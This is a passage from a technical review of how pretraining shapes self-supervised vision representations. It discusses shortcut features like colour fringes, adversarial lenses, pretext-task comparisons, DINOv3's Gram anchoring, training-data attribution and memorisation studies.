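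The benefit of blurring shrank to 0.04 points when Mundhenk and colleagues added their other improvements. They think this is because one of those improvements turned some pictures upside down and made the network identify the turn as well as the arrangement. The same fringe indicates the upper left of an upright picture and the lower right of an inverted one, so it is no longer a reliable clue to position.

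Pictures of the first-layer filters show that networks trained with these turns still had filters that responded to colour fringes, while networks trained on blurred colours had none. The retraining therefore confirms that fringes in the training pictures produced the filters, but it also shows that a network can visibly learn a shortcut feature with almost no loss of later accuracy.

### Training a network to find the shortcuts

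The discovery of colour fringes depended on somebody noticing an odd set of neighbours. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the search with a second network, which they call a lens. The lens alters each training picture to make the pretext task harder, with a penalty for changing the pixels too much:

$$L_{\text{lens}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\sum_i\|x_i-\mathrm{lens}(x_i)\|^2$$

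Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the main network does worse. The lens and the main network train together, and the difference between the original and altered pictures shows which features the lens has removed.

Minderer and colleagues first added shortcuts to CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a network to predict the pictures' rotation. With clean pictures, a classifier using the network's representation identified objects with 81.8% accuracy. A small arrow in the corner of every picture, which revealed the rotation, reduced this to 17.8%. When the lens learned to remove the arrow, accuracy recovered to 76.8%. Artificial colour fringes had a similar effect. The cause is certain here because the researchers added the shortcuts themselves and trained the network with and without them.

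On ImageNet, the lens for rotation concealed text and watermarks, but also the heads and feet of animals. When the penalty allowed only small changes to a picture of dogs, the lens altered their eyes and noses first. These changes give some of the evidence that a heat map of RotNet's rotation logits would have provided. The network seems to use both the object parts that Gidaris and colleagues had in mind and simpler clues. For patch positions, the lens mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, so it found the earlier shortcut without anyone specifying it in advance.

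Training with the lens improved the probe's ImageNet accuracy for all four pretext tasks. So did training with FGSM, a standard method that changes pixels slightly to increase the network's error.

| Pretext task | Ordinary training | With FGSM | With the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| Matching altered copies | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Patch position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
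| Jigsaw puzzle | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% |

FGSM achieved most of the lens's improvement on rotation and nearly all of it on patch position, even though its changes don't correspond to anything as recognisable as a watermark. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making training harder in general rather than from removing the particular features visible in the lens's pictures. Those pictures are also more likely to show shortcuts that the lens can remove by changing few pixels. Removing a colour shift across the whole picture incurs a large penalty, so the lens may leave the shift in place even if the network relies on it.

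Minderer and colleagues also trained networks on the rotation task using a million frames from YouTube videos instead of ImageNet. They then looked for the pictures that the ImageNet and YouTube lenses treated most differently. The ImageNet lens made larger changes to pictures of dogs, which are unusually common in ImageNet. The YouTube lens made larger changes to pictures with strong horizontal and vertical edges, and was more sensitive to overlaid text. This is good evidence that the training data affect which shortcuts a network learns. The researchers suspect that the black bars around many video frames explain the larger changes to pictures with strong edges. They could test this by cropping off the bars and training again.

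## What evidence can show how pretraining shaped a representation?

A heat-map method computes a map $m(\theta,x)$ using only a network's final weights $\theta$ and a picture $x$. If two training histories ended in the same weights, they would give identical maps for every picture, so we could not tell from the maps which history the network had.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different training data can, in principle, lead to the same weights, up to a small error at each step. A training step depends only on the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $(w-x)^2$ on example $x$. The batches {1, 3} and {0, 4} both have an average gradient of $2(w-2)$, so they move the weight by the same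 amount.

Thudi and colleagues worked with networks trained on labels and deliberately searched for matching batches. Two ordinary pretraining runs are very unlikely to end in the same weights by chance. The problem in practice is that a map summarises the weights in very few numbers. A 14-by-14 map has 196 numbers, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so very different networks can produce similar maps. When Gidaris and colleagues compared where RotNet and a network trained with labels were active, the two seemed to produce similar maps.

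### Does it help to know the pretext task?

Researchers usually know a network's pretext task, architecture and training data. One could therefore object that a map doesn't need to identify the history, because the documentation already does. That is a good reply to the argument as I have stated it for identical weights, but it doesn't recover what people usually want to know. To say that a pretext task $T$ produced some feature of a map is to compare two networks:

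$$m(\theta_{T},x)-m(\theta_{T'},x)$$

Here $\theta_{T'}$ stands for the weights after pretraining on a different task, with everything else unchanged. The documentation and the map supply only the first term.

Networks with different training have a lot in common, so guessing the second term is risky. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how similar 22,248 pictures of objects were to one another in the representations of each of 162 networks. They broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Differences in architecture, training objective and training data did not explain why some dimensions were widely shared. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, so the shared dimensions seem to come from training, but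 not from any one kind.

People who looked at the top pictures for each dimension found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. This makes it harder to recognise a pretext task in a picture, because the features that are easiest to interpret tend to be the least distinctive. The less shared dimensions still contributed about as much to the networks' similarities as the more shared ones.

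Knowing the training task helps more to explain a feature that is rare in networks trained in other ways. One such feature is the strong effect of position that Yu and colleagues found in the keys of networks trained to predict hidden patches. The task is plausibly responsible, but Yu and colleagues compared published networks, which also differed in their training data.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra warns against plausible accounts of this kind. A feature may have been useful early in training and later lost its function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Saphra's examples are mostly language models, but the advice to repeat the analysis on several checkpoints and support causal claims with interventions applies here too.

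### Changing the pretext task

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared pretext tasks by training small autoencoders on handwritten digits. One learned to reproduce the picture, one to remove added noise, and one to fill in missing parts. They also trained a classifier with labels. They then made label-free feature-importance maps for the encoders and measured how strongly the maps from different tasks correlated, averaging over five runs.

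| | Reconstruction | Denoising | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Filling in | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification with labels | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The classifier's maps resemble the autoencoders' maps about as much as the autoencoders' maps resemble each other. Adding labels therefore changed the maps no more than switching pretext tasks did. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different pretext tasks don't produce interchangeable representations.

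The table doesn't compare networks trained on the *same* task from different random starting weights, which is the most important comparison for testing this conclusion. If their maps also correlated at about 0.4, the differences in the table could be due to chance, whereas a correlation of 0.9 would mean that the pretext task matters a great deal. Five runs per task would give ten such pairs for each task. The paper's standard deviations, of 0.02 or less, are no substitute because they show only that the average correlation between tasks was stable. The individual maps could still have changed completely from run to run.

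It is also unclear what correlation to expect from unrelated maps. The maps were made with Gradient SHAP, which multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, the empty background scores zero in every map, which makes the maps look alike. Suppose a digit fills 4 of 20 pixels, and one map scores those four pixels 2, 2, 0 and 0 while another scores them 2, 0, 2 and 0. The correlation is zero within the digit but 0.44 over the whole picture. Real scores can be negative, which would weaken this effect, so I wouldn't take the example as an estimate. But it shows that a correlation of 0.44 doesn't necessarily mean the maps are similar within the digit.

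In a larger and more recent experiment, *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without iBOT, one part of the training used for DINOv2 and DINOv3. In iBOT, the student network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict the teacher's output for the hidden patches. Within each size, the other settings were the same.

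One study tested whether patches in a small crop could be matched to patches in the full picture. A match counted as correct if the most similar patch in the full picture lay inside the cropped area. The study also trained linear decoders to recover six kinds of information about a patch's appearance, such as its average colour and texture.

| Size of transformer | Change in matching accuracy after adding iBOT | Appearance information in the last layer |
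|---|---|---|
| Small | −11.8 points | Broadly unchanged |
| Base | −16.9 points | Broadly unchanged |
| Large | +3.3 points | Lower on all six measures |
| Huge | +4.0 points | Lower on all six measures |

The design varies iBOT while holding architecture and data fixed, so it supports a causal claim that a comparison of published networks can't. But the effect of predicting hidden patches on a representation changes direction with model size. Testing only the base transformer would have suggested that this task harms matching and has no effect on appearance.

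The experiment still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prediction task. Turning on iBOT also hides some patches from the student while it learns to match whole views, which changes the augmentation. Training with the hidden patches but without the extra loss would separate the two effects.

Weng and colleagues mapped how similar every image patch was to a chosen one, such as a patch on a window. In the base transformer, adding iBOT spread the similarity over the whole building. In the large transformer, the maps followed fine structures such as windows, yet the decoders recovered *less* about pixels and texture from the last layer. The researchers note that a sharper map doesn't establish that this information can still be recovered.

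### Changing the training pictures

In the single-photograph experiment, Asano and colleagues changed the training pictures but kept the pretext task and architecture the same. Besides RotNet, they tested BiGAN, which learns an encoder together with an image generator, and DeepCluster, a clustering method similar to SeLa. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of probes on each AlexNet layer for DeepCluster and three comparison networks.

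| Pretraining | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| DeepCluster, 1,000 pictures | 19.5% | 29.8% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| Labels, all of ImageNet | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

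Training on a single photograph gave the second layer 94% of the improvement over random weights that DeepCluster gained from all of ImageNet, but gave the fifth layer 42%. The variety of the training pictures therefore matters mainly in the deeper layers.

The choice of pretext task also seems to matter little in the early layers. When trained on the same photograph, the three methods had probe accuracies within 0.8 points of one another in the first layer and 1.3 in the second. When trained on all of ImageNet, their fifth-layer accuracies ranged from 28.0% for BiGAN to 36.5% for RotNet. Similar probe accuracy doesn't mean that two layers contain the same features, but it is another reason not to expect an early layer's map to reveal the pretext task.

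Augmentation seems to account for much of what the early layers learned. In a separate experiment, Asano and colleagues trained a related generator-based method on one drawing and tested it on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the fourth layer reached 47.8% accuracy, hardly better than the 47.3% for random weights. Cropping at random scales raised this to 59.1%, and adding rotation and colour changes raised it to 63.5%.

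Augmentation also complicates the main comparison, because the single photograph was augmented much more strongly than the ImageNet pictures, with crops as small as a thousandth of its area. So when training on one photograph gives a better first layer than training on a million pictures, the stronger augmentation may be the reason. Training on all of ImageNet with the same augmentation would help test this.

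Asano and colleagues also displayed the first-layer filters and found that their appearance poorly predicted their usefulness. BiGAN's filters included many clean edge detectors and DeepCluster's included many redundant spots, but probes on the two networks did about equally well. Appearance was still somewhat informative, since networks trained on the drawing had blurrier filters and did worse.

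### Following the maps through training

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that most interpretability research treats the trained network as static. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should learn to predict outcomes from early in training, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the desired properties. Maps helped to motivate one such intervention, in the training of DINOv3.

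DINOv3 combines an image-level loss like DINO's with iBOT's patch-level loss. As its 7-billion-parameter network trained, a probe's accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. To find out why, the researchers mapped how similar one chosen patch was to all the others. At 200,000 steps, the maps were smooth and concentrated on related areas. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen one. Someone who saw only a map of the finished network might have concluded that it had never learned good patch features.

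The repair was a new loss, called Gram anchoring. It compares the similarities between patches with those in an earlier checkpoint. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current patch vectors, scaled to length one, and the rows of $X_G$ are those of the earlier checkpoint, then

$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Suppose two patches had vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier checkpoint, giving a similarity of 0. If they are now (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the loss is zero, because both have turned by the same angle. If they are now (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8 and the loss is 1.28. The features can therefore keep changing as long as the pattern of similarities stays the same.

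This loss was added only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. When used as the reference, checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 was harmful. Changing the patch similarities changed the segmentation results, which is strong evidence that they affect segmentation but weaker evidence about what had damaged them.

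*DINOv3* attributes the damage to the image-level loss coming to dominate the patch-level loss. Some observations fit this account. The patches became steadily more similar to the class token during training, and Gram anchoring lowered the patch-level loss without much affecting the image-level one. The learning rate, weight decay and teacher's update rate were constant after the start, so a change in the schedule can't explain a decline that began at 200,000 steps. Testing the account would still require retraining with a different balance between the losses.

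Weng and colleagues followed the same kind of training with and without iBOT, the patch-level loss. In the small and base transformers, patch matching often deteriorated late in training with iBOT, but generally improved or held steady without it, so the image-level loss alone wasn't enough to cause the decline at those sizes. The large and huge transformers showed no sustained decline even with iBOT. This doesn't necessarily refute DINOv3's account, since its 7-billion-parameter network was much bigger and trained on over a thousand times as many pictures, and DINOv3 measured segmentation rather than matching. But it does suggest that the decline depends on the combination of losses and size, and perhaps on the length of training, rather than on one loss alone.

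Weng and colleagues also varied the reference checkpoint in Gram anchoring. In the base transformer, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with an earlier checkpoint of the same network, and to 40.8% with a checkpoint trained without iBOT. In the large transformer, the checkpoint trained without iBOT improved the recovery of appearance but made patch matching worse. The apparent repair may therefore be a transfer of whatever the reference network does well.

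A series of checkpoints adds the order of events, which rules out any explanation that puts a cause after its effect. But every part of the training recipe acts at every step, so the series alone can't show that the pretext task caused a change. According to Thudi and colleagues, even complete checkpoints don't prove which pictures a network used, because someone could have substituted other batches at each step. This matters more for an audit than for a research team with reliable records.

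### Tracing a representation to training pictures

Example importance asks which training pictures affected the result for a given test picture. The direct way to measure this is to remove a training picture, retrain the network, and see how much the loss on the test picture changes. Since that is too slow to do for every picture, researchers approximate it. With $L$ for the loss, $x$ for the test picture, $x^n$ for training picture $n$ of $N$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence function estimates the change as

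$$\frac1N\,\nabla L(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x^n,\theta)$$

Suppose a network has one weight, the gradients for the two pictures are 2 and 3, $H$ is 4, and there are 100 training pictures. Removing the training picture would then raise the test loss by about 0.015. A larger $H$ makes the estimate smaller because the other training pictures limit how far the weight moves when one is removed.

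TracIn uses checkpoints instead. With $\theta_t$ for the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, its score is

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(x,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(x^n,\theta_t)$$

If the learning rate is 0.1, and at two checkpoints the test picture's gradients are 2 and 1 and the training picture's are 3 and −1, the score is 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5. Training on that picture helped at the first checkpoint and slightly hurt at the second. The influence function cannot show this difference because it uses only the final weights.

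Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted both formulas to networks trained without labels. They replaced the labelled loss with the pretext loss, and took gradients only for the encoder's weights, so that the scores don't reflect a decoder that researchers will discard. This works for autoencoders, whose loss is computed separately for each picture. As they acknowledge, it has no obvious extension to contrastive methods such as SimCLR, because the loss for one picture depends on the others in the batch.

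For SimCLR, some methods rank training pictures by how close their representations are to the test picture's, or find a weighted average of training representations that reproduces it. Both are easy to compute, but they don't show how pretraining shaped the representation. A training picture of a dog can have a representation close to the test picture's even if removing that picture from the training set would have changed nothing. One could rank pictures that the network never trained on in the same way.

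Their check also doesn't show whether the highest-ranked training pictures shaped the representation. Those pictures shared the test picture's class much more often than the lowest-ranked ones did, which shows only that the rankings find related pictures. Testing whether they shaped the representation would require removing them and retraining.

They also used nearness to compare the pretext tasks in the digit experiment. The rankings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.12 between autoencoders, and at 0.06 to 0.07 between the autoencoders and the classifier. They call the second set of correlations substantially lower, and suggest that labels lead the classifier to group pictures differently. That makes sense, but the standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.04, and they again report no comparison between two runs of the same task.

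### What has the network memorised?

Studies of memorisation come closer to the ideal of removing pictures and retraining. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) divided ImageNet into three separate sets, $A$, $B$ and a public set. They pretrained one network on $A$ and another, in the same way, on $B$. They then cropped a piece of background, containing none of the labelled object, from a picture in $A$ and used each network to find the crop's nearest neighbours in the public set. They guessed the missing object from the neighbours' classes.

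Sometimes both networks are correct. Any network trained on enough pictures of dams may associate a crop of a concrete wall with a dam. A crop from another picture of a dam showed only water. The network trained on $B$ placed it near sea turtles and submarines, while the one trained on $A$ placed it near dams. If we had seen only the neighbours from the network trained on $A$, the association between water and dams might have seemed reasonable. Comparing the two networks shows that it depended on the training set.

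The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the two networks, with each network's accuracy measured on the 20% of pictures where its guesses are most confident. For VICReg trained on 300,000 pictures, the score rose from under 10% after 250 passes through the data to over 30% after 1,000. The gap between a probe's accuracy on training and test pictures, which is the usual sign of overfitting, changed by only a few percentage points over the same period.

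Meehan and colleagues also allowed for chance, unlike most of the studies above. After 1,000 passes, the network trained on $A$ was right and the network trained on $B$ was wrong for more than 15% of the pictures in $A$. The reverse was true for under 5%, which must be luck because the network trained on $B$ had never seen those pictures. From the difference, they conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

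The amount of memorisation varied greatly between methods. VICReg and Barlow Twins scored above 30%, SimCLR 10.0% and BYOL 8.0%, compared with 8.9% for a network trained with labels. These differences may partly reflect the settings chosen for each method rather than the training objectives. Increasing the weight on invariance in VICReg's loss greatly reduced its score, with little effect on a probe's accuracy, and SimCLR's score also depended on its temperature $\tau$. Meehan and colleagues say they can't yet explain why some settings lead to so much memorisation.

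Most of their measurements also concern the projection head's output. The score was lower for the encoder's output, but they could still reconstruct some training pictures from it with RCDM. In some cases, the reconstructions showed more than the object's class. The nearest neighbours for crops of badger photographs showed the right species, European or American, even though ImageNet puts both in one class.

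A high score can't be attributed to an individual picture, because the comparison network was trained without any of $A$. If $A$ contained several nearly identical photographs of one dam, the network trained on $A$ could have learned the association from any of them. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) defines memorisation by leaving out a single picture. It measures the average distance between the representations of that picture's augmented views, and compares encoders trained without the picture to encoders trained with it. If the average distance is 0.5 without the picture and 0.2 with it, the memorisation score is 0.3. This score is closer to the pretext task, since many of these methods train encoders to bring views together, but in principle each picture needs its own set of encoders.

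*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) found that memorisation increases with depth. This agrees with Asano and colleagues' finding that varied training pictures matter more in the deeper layers. But units that strongly memorise individual pictures were spread throughout the encoder, so early layers can be mostly generic and still contain traces of particular pictures.

How much memorisation a study finds also depends on what it measures. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which measures memorisation in CLIP, points out that the déjà vu test for such networks counts objects and ignores spatial relationships and visual patterns. In the déjà vu study of CLIP, reducing memorisation made the network less useful, while *Captured by Captions*, using a different measure, found no such trade-off.
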